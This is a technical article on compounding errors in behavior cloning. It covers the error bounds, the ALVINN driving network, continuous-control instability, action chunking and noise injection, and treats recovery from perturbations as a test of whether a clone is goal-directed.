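# Compounding errors in behavior cloning, and recovery from unfamiliar states as a test of goal-directedness

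## Behavior cloning and the question of what a clone has learned

Behavior cloning teaches a machine a task by example. An expert, usually a person, performs the task while a computer records the expert's observations and actions. A learning algorithm then fits a model that predicts the action from the observation, and the model controls the machine. The method dates to the late 1980s, when researchers first tried to steer a van with a small neural network. Park and Levine note in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) that it is still the main basis of large-scale robot control.

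The best-known weakness of behavior cloning is that a small mistake can carry the machine into a situation that none of the recordings cover, where it is likely to make a larger one. This weakness also suggests a way to test what the machine has learned, by disturbing it in the middle of the task and watching whether it works its way back to the intended result or wanders further off. How much we can conclude from either response depends on how the machine was trained and how it was disturbed.

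### Copying as prediction

An agent is anything that acts, such as a robot, a driving program or a character in a game. Its state is its situation at a given step, such as the positions of a robot arm and the objects around it. A policy is a rule, usually a trained network, that maps what the agent observes to an action. Some policies return a single action, and others return a probability for each available action, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) explain in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and the actions an expert took in them. A task's horizon, written T, is its number of steps. Even a short task can have a long horizon. For example, a robot arm that receives 50 commands a second, the rate in Park and Levine's simulated tasks, takes 1,000 steps in 20 seconds.

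Behavior cloning treats the demonstrations as a pile of labeled examples. Each state is an input, and the expert's action in that state is the correct answer. This is the same supervised learning that produces a program for naming the animal in a photograph, with "steer slightly left" in place of "cat". Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the objective as

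π̂ = argmin over π of E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d\*

Here d\* is the distribution of states that the expert visits, and the loss ℓ(s, π) measures how badly policy π matches the expert in state s. In the simplest version, the loss is 1 when the policy's action differs from the expert's and 0 otherwise, so training minimizes the share of recorded steps on which the policy disagrees with the expert. The resulting policy is called a clone, and its per-step error, ε, is the chance that its action differs from the expert's in a state the expert would visit. Other versions use a different loss, such as squared distance for steering angles. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model on recorded actions is the same procedure applied to a pretrained network.

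The formula has no term for whether the task succeeded. A clone trained on recordings of someone opening doors gets a perfect score if it matches the hand movements, and it would get the same score if the recordings stopped before any door opened.

In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the policy so that its actions earn more reward in total. If the reward is for an open door, any motion that opens the door earns it, and even a faithful copy of the expert's motion earns nothing if the door stays shut. The training data come from the policy's own attempts, including its mistakes, rather than from an expert, so a policy that keeps getting stuck in a corner also gets practice at leaving it. According to Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, this takes thousands or millions of steps of trial and error, whereas cloning uses a fixed set of recordings.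 Foster, Block and Misra (2024) say in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that for many tasks, such as grasping an object, a person can easily show the right behavior but would struggle to write a reward that produces it.

### Why a clone leaves its training data behind

Supervised learning assumes that test inputs will resemble training inputs. This is often reasonable for a program that names animals in photographs, and calling a cat a dog has no effect on which photograph comes next. A policy's actions, however, change the inputs it receives later. If a driving policy steers a little too far right, the next camera image shows the road from that position, and the policy must choose its next action from that image.

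Training minimizes a clone's error over d\*, the states the expert visits, but the clone has to perform in the states its own actions lead to. The gap between those two sets of states is called covariate shift, a covariate being an input variable. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, defines the term in its general statistical sense, as a mismatch between training data and deployment data. Cloning is distinctive because the policy's own actions cause the mismatch. A mistake leads to a state slightly outside the demonstrations, where the clone's predictions are less reliable, so the next mistake is more likely and may be larger. Ross and colleagues show that in the worst case the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the horizon, though Foster and colleagues identify conditions under which it does not.

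A low error on recorded data can hide the problem. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns from human drivers how to behave at a yellow light. Suppose the car's inputs include its own previous action. People who are braking at one instant are nearly always braking at the next, so the rule "repeat the last action" predicts the recordings extremely well, including those held back for testing. The rule fails on the road because once the car brakes by mistake, "brake" becomes an input to its next decision, and it brakes again.

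Researchers disagree about how to diagnose this failure. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) attributed it to causal confusion, in which the clone mistakes a correlate of the expert's decision for the reason behind it. Spencer and colleagues answer that the data contain all the relevant variables, and that a flexible enough model with unlimited recordings of every kind of situation would get the decision right. They attribute the failure to ordinary covariate shift, made worse by feedback. Both diagnoses imply that a policy's score on recorded steps is a poor guide to how well it will drive. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, therefore recommends running the policy through the whole task as well as measuring its prediction error.

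### The driver who never leaves the middle of the road

The problem was already evident in one of the earliest clones, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built in the late 1980s to drive a modified Chevy van. Pomerleau reports in *ALVINN* that the first version trained on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, not on a person's driving. Each picture was labeled with the turn that would bring the van to the center of the road seven meters ahead. The pictures placed the van at many positions and angles, so many of them showed the view from the wrong part of the road, along with the appropriate correction. The network later drove a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second.

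Artificial pictures were slow to make, and pictures of multilane or off-road driving would have needed a far more elaborate generator, so Pomerleau switched to having the network copy a human driver. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the new method. A person drove the van for about five minutes while the network trained on each camera image, with the person's current steering direction as the correct answer.

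A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no views from the road's edge and no examples of steering back from it. The network steers less accurately than the driver and will eventually reach the edge, where it has no example to follow. Better driving makes this gap worse, since a clumsy driver would have recorded some recoveries. Pomerleau, who had anticipated the problem in the earlier paper, created the missing views by shifting and rotating the real images.

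Straight roads caused a related difficulty. If the person drove down a long straight stretch near the end of the session, the network could lose what it had learned about curves and steer straight ahead whatever the camera showed. Steering straight ahead and following the road are the same behavior on a straight stretch, and they differ only where the road bends.

### Two explanations of the same success

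In a simpler example, an agent has to cross a grid of cells to a door in the east wall. Several routes lead there, but the expert takes the same one in every demonstration, a corridor that runs due east to the door. A clone trained on these demonstrations walks down the corridor and reaches the door every time, but this doesn't settle what it has learned.

The clone may have learned a door rule, which steps to whichever neighboring cell leaves the shortest remaining path to the door, or an east rule, which always steps east. Both rules give the expert's action in every cell of the corridor, so both have zero loss on the training data and on any held-out demonstrations. More demonstrations along the same corridor would not separate them, because the loss counts only states that the expert visits, and the two rules agree in all of them.

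The two rules stand for two general explanations of a successful clone:

- **Outcome-seeking** means choosing actions because of the result they lead to, so that behavior changes when the route to that result changes.
- **Trajectory reproduction** means repeating demonstrated action patterns without sensitivity to whether they still lead to the result.

Suppose that, halfway along the corridor, something pushes the agent two cells south through a gap in the side. This push is a perturbation, meaning a change imposed during the task. Under the door rule, the agent goes back through the gap, or takes another route if that is now shorter. Both are forms of recovery, which is progress toward completing the original task by any route. Under the east rule, the agent continues east until it meets the wall two cells south of the door, then keeps pressing against it. This is an example of drift, which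 is a continued or growing departure from the task.

The explanations may predict different behavior once the clone is off the path, but not necessarily after every push. A clone with no sensitivity to the door would still get back if a few demonstrations included a stumble and a return. A clone that seeks the outcome could fail to get back because the view from outside the corridor is so unfamiliar that it misjudges where it is.

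Trained networks can perform similarly in familiar conditions and behave differently elsewhere. Pomerleau trained one ALVINN network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network drove well in the direction of training. In the other direction, with the ditch on its left, it stayed on the road but swerved from side to side. Pomerleau examined the network's internal units and found only weak detectors for the road. The steering depended mostly on the position of the ditch. During training, "follow the road" and "keep the ditch at a fixed distance on the right" had required the same steering.

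Park and Levine found a similar split in a much more tightly controlled experiment. They trained clones of a simulated robot arm on effectively unlimited demonstrations from a scripted controller, which rules out a shortage of data as the cause. The clones differed only in the scale of their input numbers, such as whether the values for spatial position were ten times larger or ten times smaller. All the clones had the same information and almost the same training and validation errors, yet their success at the task differed substantially. On one task, Park and Levine also compared each clone's actions with the controller's in the states the clone itself reached. The error in those states tracked success better than the error in demonstrated states did. The result concerns competence rather than goals, and the demonstrations were scripted, though the script was built to resemble human movement.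 The experiment does show that near-identical scores on the demonstrations do not determine how a clone behaves in other states, even with unlimited data of the same kind.

Some clones have worked without representing a goal. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, describe a 1992 experiment in which three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times through a fixed plan, from takeoff to landing. A program turned the roughly 90,000 recorded control actions into decision trees, which are nested if-then rules that a person can read. One takeoff rule amounts to holding the pitch level if the nose is more than four degrees up, and otherwise pulling up hard if the plane is moving. That stage was meant to take the plane to 2,000 feet, but the rule does not include altitude. Hand-written code kept track of which stage the flight had reached. The clones flew well, and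 more smoothly than the pilots they copied, because the learning program had pruned away the pilots' inconsistencies. But they could fail entirely in situations outside the range of the recordings. Bain and Sammut attribute this to the missing goals, arguing that a clone cannot choose flexibly in a new situation without some representation of how an action serves a goal.

Learning from demonstrations can still involve goals. In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut had their system learn a pilot's goal settings separately from the control skill that achieves them, and it could reuse what it had learned on a flight path with new maneuvers. The designers, however, supplied the division between goals and skill. Inverse reinforcement learning goes further by estimating the reward the expert seems to be pursuing, then training a policy to obtain it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe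 the difference as learning how an expert acts versus asking why. Plain behavior cloning has no step for inferring the expert's goals. If a cloned network has become sensitive to outcomes, it did so as a by-product of predicting actions, and nobody can check this by reading a large network the way they could read the 1992 decision trees.

If learning to predict expert actions tends to make a system seek outcomes, then AI systems that learn from records of human behavior may come to pursue goals that nobody specified or rewarded. If it tends to make a system reproduce trajectories instead, such training does not create goals by default, and any goals would have to come from another source, such as reinforcement learning or deliberate design.

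## How small errors compound over a long task

A clone that errs once in a thousand steps has about a 63% chance of making at least one mistake over a task of 1,000 steps. The damage depends on what happens after the mistake. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derives the worst case.

### The quadratic bound

Suppose each step of a task has a cost between 0 and 1, and write J(π) for the expected total cost of policy π over T steps. With π\* for the expert and π̂ for the clone, the bound is

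J(π̂) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

The proof is short if the expert always takes the same action in the same state. The expert performs the task, and at every step we record which action the clone would have chosen. The chance of disagreement, averaged over the steps, is ε, so the chance of at least one disagreement in the whole run is at most Tε. In a run with no disagreement, the clone would have taken the same actions, reached the same states and incurred the same cost. In a run with a disagreement, the clone's extra cost is at most 1 per step, or T in total. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε times T, or T²ε.

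One factor of T is the number of steps at which the policy can make an error, and the other is the number of steps that a single error can spoil. Doubling the length of the task doubles both, so the bound quadruples. For ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 at 100 steps and 40 at 200. At 1,000 steps it reaches 1,000, which is the maximum possible for a task of that length, so it gives no information.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a more detailed version of the same reasoning. If the chance of error is ε on every step, the first error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and spoils at most the T − t + 1 steps from t onward. Summing over t gives an expected total of at most about T²ε/2 spoiled steps when Tε is small, because the first error, if there is one, comes on average about halfway through the task.

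Some problems really do behave this way. Suppose a program must output the same symbol, A, T times in a row, and the only thing it sees is its own previous output. Shown a correct A, it outputs B with probability ε. After that it copies B just as faithfully as it copied A, until another slip turns it back. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2

which for ε = 0.001 is 4.7 at 100 steps and 17.7 at 200. Ross and colleagues take this formula from a 2006 sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen, and they note that it grows in proportion to T²ε when ε is small.

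Ross and Bagnell's example reaches the full T²ε bound. Each run starts in a state that never recurs. A clone could err there with probability Tε and match the expert everywhere else, and its error averaged over the T steps would still be only ε. An error in the first state leads to a state the clone can't leave, where every step adds a penalty of 1. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the clone makes this error in one run out of ten, yet it matches the expert on 99.9% of recorded steps.

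Rajaraman and colleagues object that this example is weak evidence about cloning as a method. A clone with that error rate would fail badly, but training would not produce such a clone, since a single demonstration shows the correct turn. They therefore looked for a more general limit, and proved that for any learning method there is some problem on which the extra cost after n demonstrations is at least on the order of |S|T²/n, where |S| is the number of distinct states. Some states do not appear in any demonstration, and there the learner has no information about what the expert would do or where any action leads, so its choice is arbitrary.

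Cloning achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic, so in the worst case no method can beat it without knowing how actions change the state. This includes DAgger, which asks the expert for advice in states the learner reaches. Given an exact model of the environment, Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm copies the expert in recorded states and uses the model to choose its actions elsewhere. Its shortfall relative to the expert grows with T^1.5 instead of T².

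### A task with two states

The worst case assumes that a clone never gets back from a mistake. A model with just two states shows how much depends on this. An agent on the path leaves it with probability ε at each step, and an agent off the path returns with probability r. The agent starts on the path, and each step that ends off the path costs 1. If p(t) is the chance of being off the path after t steps, then

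p(t + 1) = (1 − r)·p(t) + ε·(1 − p(t))

With p(0) = 0, the solution is

p(t) = ε/(ε + r) · [1 − (1 − ε − r)^t]

Adding p(t) over all T steps gives the expected number of steps off the path. These are the results for ε = 0.001:

| Chance of return per step (r) | Average time away | Off-path steps, T = 100 | Off-path steps, T = 200 | Growth when T doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never returns | 4.9 | 18.8 | 3.9 times |
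| 0.01 | 100 steps | 3.6 | 10.9 | 3.0 times |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 0.90 | 1.9 | 2.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.0 times |

When an agent never returns to the path, its time off the path grows nearly quadratically with the length of the task, as in the worst case. Growth is linear for an agent that returns within a couple of steps, and over 200 steps that agent spends about one forty-seventh as much time off the path. Growth stays close to linear whenever the average time away, 1/r, is short compared with the task.

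All four agents have the same ε, so they would get the same score on held-out demonstrations. Because the expert never leaves the path, the demonstrations contain no information about r. A recovery test measures r directly by putting the agent off the path and recording how often and how quickly it comes back.

A real task has many off-path states, and r will vary among them. A clone's own slips may leave it a few centimeters off its path, while an experimenter's push may leave it much farther away, so the r measured in a test can differ from the r that governs compounding. The two-state model also counts only a return to the original path as recovery, although an agent that finishes the task by another route has recovered too.

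### What the expert could repair

Ross and colleagues' bound accounts for the expert's ability to recover from mistakes. Their recoverability constant, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the expected cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then letting the expert finish. Then u is the largest value of Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, π\*(s)) at any step, in any state the clone can reach. For a car drifting within a wide lane, u is small, because a good driver corrects the drift quickly. At the edge of a cliff, u can be close to T.

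To derive the bound, imagine the clone handing over to the expert partway through. Let J(t) be the expected cost when the clone acts for the first t steps and the expert does the rest. J(0) is the expert's cost and J(T) is the clone's, so the gap between them is a sum of T small differences:

J(π̂) − J(π\*) = [J(1) − J(0)] + [J(2) − J(1)] + … + [J(T) − J(T − 1)]

Consider the difference J(t) − J(t − 1). In both cases the clone acts before step t and the expert acts after it, so all that changes is who acts at step t. If the clone would choose the expert's action there, the difference is zero. If not, it is at most u. Each difference is therefore at most u times the chance that the clone errs at step t, and the sum gives

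J(π̂) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε′

Because the clone has controlled every step up to t, ε′ is its error rate in the states its own actions lead to, whereas the ε in the quadratic bound is its error rate in the expert's states. Ross and colleagues use the same letter for both and write this bound as uTε, so it is easy to misread as a guarantee for any clone with a low error on demonstrations.

In the two-state task, a clone's error rate on the demonstrations can be far from its error rate in its own states. If the expert always steps straight back onto the path, u is 1. The clone that never returns has an error rate of 0.001 on the demonstrations. Multiplying u, T and that rate gives 0.1 for a 100-step task, but the clone spends 4.9 steps off the path. Because it is wrong on every step it takes off the path, its error rate in its own states, ε′, is 0.049, and uTε′ gives the correct 4.9.

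Ross and colleagues point out that u stays constant as tasks get longer if the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps. In the worst case u is of the order of T, so the bound is quadratic again and a learner with a low ε′ can still do badly. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) describes a car that learns to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert just keeps the wheel straight, which is very easy to copy, so a method that rewards only agreement with the expert could produce a policy that drives off the cliff.

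Their paper also shows how a learner can fail by relying on the expert's ability to repair mistakes. In its example, two roads lead to a goal, a short one along a narrow ridge and a longer, safer one. The expert can drive the ridge without trouble, but no policy available to the learner can stay on it. If the learner judges each action by what the expert could achieve afterwards, it chooses the ridge and eventually falls, even though it could have driven the longer road safely. A small u means only that a skilled driver could recover. The clone's own chance of recovering is r, which can be zero even in a task where u is 1.

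### When cloning does not compound

For years, many researchers assumed that error in behavior cloning normally grows with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that, under certain conditions, the error need not depend on length at all. Their analysis uses the logarithmic loss, −log π(a|s), which is zero if the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability falls toward zero.

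The advantage of the logarithmic loss is that minimizing it selects the policy under which the recorded runs, taken whole, are most probable, so the analysis does not depend on the number of steps in a run. Adding the logarithms over a run gives the logarithm of a product, and that product is the policy's contribution to the probability of the whole run. The environment's contribution is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which one is selected.

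A simplified case shows why. Suppose the learner chooses among |Π| candidate policies, each of which always takes the same action in a given state, and suppose one of them is the expert's. Training eliminates every candidate that fails to reproduce all n demonstrations. Now take a candidate that would depart from the expert somewhere in a share q of the expert's runs. It survives n demonstrations with probability (1 − q)^n, which is at most e^(−qn). The chance that any candidate this bad survives is at most |Π|e^(−qn), and this equals a chosen failure probability δ when

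q = log(|Π|/δ)/n

With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, q is 1.8%. We can be 99% confident that the clone departs from the expert in at most 1.8% of runs, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

A departure can reduce a run's reward by at most R, the largest total reward a run can earn, so the expected loss is at most Rq. Foster and colleagues prove the same result, up to a constant factor, for any deterministic expert in the class, even if the other candidates act partly at random. If the expert also acts partly at random, the general bound shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, but it still doesn't depend explicitly on T.

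Three assumptions carry the result:

- The expert's policy must be in the learner's class, meaning that some setting of the network would reproduce it exactly.
- The policy must share its parameters across steps, as a single network does. A learner that fits a separate rule for each step has far more candidates to choose from, and log |Π| grows in proportion to T.
- The range of total reward must be under control. If the only reward is 1 for finishing the task, R is 1 and the loss does not depend on the horizon. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals T and the loss grows linearly.

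The quadratic results fit this account. The T²ε bound is quadratic in T when ε stays fixed as the task gets longer, but longer demonstrations also contain more steps to learn from. If the clone departs from the expert in a share q of runs, the average chance that it first departs on a given step is about q/T. Substituting q/T for ε turns T²ε into Tq, which is linear in T. If the learner must fit a separate rule for every step in each of |S| states, with a reward on every step, both R and log |Π| grow with T, so their product grows with T², as in Rajaraman and colleagues' limit.

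Foster and colleagues also trained clones for different horizons in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and in an Atari video game. The gap between the expert's reward and the clones' did not depend on the horizon in Walker2d, and it shrank slightly in Atari as the horizon grew.

### When the assumptions fail

The first assumption is often false in practice. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. A human driver reads a police officer's hand signals at an intersection, but a self-driving car's sensors may not detect them. A humanoid robot cannot reproduce a person's movements exactly because its body has different proportions. Even if a person records the demonstrations by remotely controlling a robot of the same model, wear and manufacturing differences can make the two robots' limbs move slightly differently.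 A robot hand may bring a peg to a hole just as the expert did, then fail to insert it because it has no sense of touch.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that compounding can return in such cases. They measure the distance between two policies by how much the distributions of their whole runs differ. In some problems, the best available policy is a small distance d from the expert, but logarithmic-loss cloning ends up at a distance on the order of Td, however much data it has. Their analysis also covers language models, since predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) is behavior cloning in which the state is the text so far.

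Rohatgi and colleagues describe a method that compares candidates over whole runs and keeps the distance within a constant multiple of d, so the demonstrations themselves do not cause the errors to compound. However, the method requires a search that is impractical for large models. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant multiple for a simple class of text-generating models. For methods that add up a separate loss for each step, they prove that a factor of the order of T is unavoidable in the worst case. They acknowledge that this last proof relies on a problem in which d is exponentially small, so it does not show how often practical systems reach the full factor.

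When the expert is imperfect, the number of demonstrations a learner needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that must match a clean expert but sees demonstrations in which each action is replaced, with probability η, by one from a noise distribution. Even if the learner knows exactly how the noise works, the number of demonstrations it needs can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − η) with every added step. With 5% noise, the resulting factor in the paper's bound is about 190 for a 100-step task and about 32,000 for a 200-step task. One way to understand this is that only 0.6% of 100-step demonstrations would be free of noise, and in the worst case only those show what the expert does near the end.

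Asking the same noisy expert for advice in the states the learner reaches reduces the growth from exponential to polynomial. Sriraman and colleagues tested this on small language models that add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate results. With a clean expert, ordinary cloning learned fastest. They then corrupted the expert's tokens with probability 0.2 until the first error, and corrupted every token after it, so the expert never recovered. Cloning learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with this expert. Their own method, in which the learner generates its most likely answer and the noisy expert gives feedback on each step, reached perfect accuracy.

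In a second experiment, a small model learned to solve grade-school math problems from a larger one. Training it with feedback on its own attempts worked substantially better than cloning, even without added noise. The small model may be unable to represent the larger one exactly, so this experiment probably involves the mismatch that Rohatgi and colleagues studied. When actions are continuous, as with steering angles, errors can also grow exponentially.

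### Why a push falls outside the guarantees

All these bounds describe a clone that starts where the expert starts and reaches unfamiliar states only through its own actions or the environment's ordinary randomness. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) states that fitting the expert's data guarantees only that the clone matches the expert near the expert's own trajectories.

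The east rule from the corridor example has an ε of zero, so the quadratic bound and the logarithmic-loss bound both guarantee that it does at least as well as the expert, however long the corridor is. It still gets stuck against the wall after a push to the south.

The same thing can happen with a clone that is merely very good. In the two-state task with ε = 0.00001 and r = 0, the clone spends an average of 0.05 steps off the path over 100 steps, and an observer would see no sign of compounding. If it is pushed off the path at the halfway point, it spends all 50 remaining steps there, about a thousand times as many. Smooth performance on ordinary runs is therefore compatible with any value of r. Rapidly growing errors are more informative because they suggest that the clone isn't correcting its own mistakes.

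The guarantees do cover pushes if the expert experienced the same kinds of pushes, equally often, while recording the demonstrations. The demonstrations then include the expert's corrections, which the clone can copy like any other action.

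## Faster error growth in continuous control, and what limits it

The bounds for discrete actions are based on how often a clone departs from the expert. But steering angles and motor commands are real numbers, so a clone's action almost never matches the expert's exactly. The clone's error then depends on how far apart the two actions are and whether the physical system shrinks or magnifies the difference. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that this error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that appear to shrink such differences.

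### Why exact agreement is out of reach

Suppose the right steering angle depends only on the car's position across the lane, with both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the angle never changes faster than the position. A learner sees the exact angle at n random positions. Neighboring positions are about 1/n apart, so the right angle can vary by only about that much between them, and a sensible guess will be off by about 1/n. But the right angle could be any of infinitely many numbers in that range, so in the worst case the chance of guessing it exactly stays at zero however many examples the learner has.

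The per-step error ε is then 1, and the quadratic bound T²ε is larger than any possible cost. Foster and colleagues' horizon-independent result has the same problem when the expert is deterministic, because it relies on the clone reproducing whole runs exactly. Rounding every action to one of a fixed set of values would make exact agreement possible again, but it introduces a small error that can also grow exponentially.

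### Stable and unstable systems

A system is exponentially stable if two copies of it that start a distance D apart and receive the same actions are at most CρᵗD apart after t steps, where C is a fixed number and ρ is between 0 and 1. The effect of a single wrong action fades at the same rate. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a gap shrinks to at most a tenth of its size in 22 steps.

An upright broom falls over by itself, but a skilled person can balance it on a palm, so the person and the broom together are stable. Similarly, a robot may be stable when the expert controls it and unstable when a clone does. Fitting the demonstrations does not guarantee that the robot and the clone are stable together, but if they are, the total error is at most a constant multiple of the clone's error on the demonstrations, however long the task.

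Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of problems in which the system is stable both by itself and with the expert in control. The expert is deterministic, and its actions change smoothly with the state. They prove that any learner that returns a smooth, deterministic policy will, on some problem in the family, have an error when it acts that is at least on the order of 1.05^T times the error it could achieve on the demonstrations, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. That factor is about 130 for a 100-step task and about 17,000 for a 200-step task. The result also covers inverse reinforcement learning and reinforcement learning from recorded data, provided the learner can't try out actions for itself.

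### Two systems that look the same in the demonstrations

A simplified version of their construction shows where the growth comes from. The state has two coordinates, x and y, and the action has two parts, a and b, which add to x and y respectively. A prime marks the value at the next step.

System A: x′ = 1.25x + 0.375y + a, and y′ = −0.375x + 0.5y + b

System B: x′ = −0.9375x + 0.375y + a, and y′ = 0.5y + b

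With no action, both systems settle at zero. System A does so only because its coordinates are coupled. A positive x drives y negative, and a negative y pulls x back down.

Half of the demonstrations start near zero with x = 0. In these, the experts for both systems choose a = −0.375y and b = 0, which keeps x at zero while y halves at every step, so the demonstrations are identical for the two systems. The other demonstrations start farther away, and the expert takes the system exactly to zero in one action. The right action follows a complicated curve that the clone can only estimate, so the clone arrives with a small nonzero x.

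The clone now needs a response to x, which no demonstration near zero contains. A smooth policy responds to a small x roughly in proportion, so its action is a = kx − 0.375y for some number k. The second term, copied from the expert, cancels the influence of y on x. This leaves

x′ = (1.25 + k)x in System A, and x′ = (k − 0.9375)x in System B

The two multipliers differ by 2.1875 for every k, so they can't both lie between −1 and 1. At least one is 1.09 or more in size, and in that system x grows by at least 9% per step. The clone has copied the part of the expert's behavior that disables System A's natural stability, but not the part that stabilizes the system in its place.

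Either expert would bring x back to zero in a single step, so the recoverability constant is small. As in the two-state task, the expert's ability to recover does not help the clone. A learner that knew the equations of its system could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable.

### Ways around the result

The proof applies to policies that are smooth, that respond only to the present state, and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. A policy that breaks any one of these conditions can escape this particular construction:

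- **Memory.** The policy can try one correction, see what happens to x, and work out which system it is in. It can even alternate blindly between the two experts' corrections, −1.25x and 0.9375x, because one of them sets x to zero and x then stays there.
- **Randomness that depends on the state.** The policy can toss a coin between the two corrections. The chance that x is still nonzero halves with every step, although each wrong guess more than doubles x.
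- **Abrupt changes.** The policy can switch between the corrections in alternating bands of distance from zero, so that a wrong correction soon moves x into a band where the policy uses the right one.

These tricks fail in general if the system is unstable without the expert. For such systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound on error that grows as 2^T for every learner, whatever kind of policy it returns, provided the state has enough dimensions. Even then, if the expert's runs are spread widely enough around their usual path, the demonstrations include responses to small displacements, and the error of ordinary cloning grows only linearly with T.

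### When doing nothing works better

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a four-dimensional version of the problem for up to 32 steps, training each policy on 8,192 demonstrations. An ordinary clone's error grew rapidly during a run. With further training, its error on held-out demonstrations fell, but its error when acting rose. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by refining random noise in stages, did better.

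The experiment also included two controllers for comparison, one that took no action and one that acted at random. Both made larger errors than the learned policies at first. But the system settled by itself, so the errors did not accumulate, and both controllers ended with less error than every learned policy.

An experimenter running a recovery test could easily misread this kind of result as evidence that the controller is goal-directed. If the experimenter pushed the system off course under the idle controller, the system would return to its resting point with no help from the controller. In the corridor example, a floor that sloped down toward the corridor could likewise return an agent that only ever steps east.

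### Acting without looking

An action chunk is a series of future actions that a policy predicts from one observation and executes without taking a new observation. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues note in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) that nearly every large robot policy since 2023 has used action chunks. Chunking seems an odd remedy for compounding error, since the robot can't respond to its mistakes until the chunk ends.

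In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that action chunks can prevent exponential error growth if the system is stable by itself. A clone that reacts at every step can magnify its own displacement each time, as in System A. During a chunk it cannot react, so the displacement fades. It may respond badly when it next observes the state, but only once per chunk. Suppose a bad response multiplies the displacement by 5, and the displacement otherwise shrinks by 10% per step. A chunk of 16 steps is then enough to make the displacement smaller after each cycle than before. If a bad response multiplied it by 50, a chunk of 38 steps would be enough.

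With long enough chunks, the clone's total error is at most a constant multiple of its error on the demonstrations, regardless of T. The proof also assumes that each chunk contains the actions of a policy that would stabilize some model of the system, though the model may be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on Tool Hang, a simulated robot-arm task that requires a precise insertion. Their expert was a trained policy that saw the full state and had no memory or randomness, so the quirks of human demonstrators could not explain the results. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly increased success, up to a point. Predicting more actions without executing more of them had much less effect.

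The arm in this task receives target positions, and a fast low-level controller keeps the system stable by moving the arm toward them. Chunking failed badly in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with no such controller.

### Adding noise to the demonstrations

Another remedy, introduced in *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017), is to add random noise to the expert's actions during a demonstration. The noise pushes the robot off course, and the expert's corrections become part of the training data. The robot actually leaves the path in DART, whereas Pomerleau created off-center views for ALVINN by altering camera images.

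The noise should resemble the finished clone's mistakes, which nobody knows in advance, so DART works in rounds. In each round, it trains a clone on the demonstrations so far and measures how the clone's actions differ from the expert's. It then shapes the next round's noise to match those differences and scales it to a guess at the final clone's error. If the clone tends to err in one direction, the next demonstrations will include more of the expert's corrections for errors in that direction.

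Laskey and colleagues tried adding noise during demonstrations by four people, who trained a robot to push clutter aside and grasp an object. The robot performed 62% better on average than with ordinary cloning. In a simulated humanoid, the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection. They note that noise doesn't help if the clone can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data. Their analysis assumes that the noise doesn't change how the expert behaves, which may not be true of people.

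Zhang and colleagues show that the noise need not be tailored to the clone. They add noise of a fixed size, equally strong in every direction, to the expert's actions in some of the demonstrations. If the expert and the system are both smooth and the expert keeps the system stable, the clone's error grows at most linearly with T, even if the system is unstable without the expert. The noise and the clone's mistakes both enter the system through actions, so the noise pushes the system farthest in the directions where mistakes would grow fastest. The demonstrations therefore contain the clearest examples of correction in those directions.

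The recordings must contain the actions the expert intended, without the added noise. In HalfCheetah, training on the noisy actions was catastrophic, while training on the intended ones matched the performance of DART and DAgger. The data should also include some undisturbed runs, because noise in many dimensions almost always moves the system some distance off the expert's path, leaving few examples of what to do on the path itself.

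If a clone trained this way recovers from a push, it may only be copying the expert's corrections.

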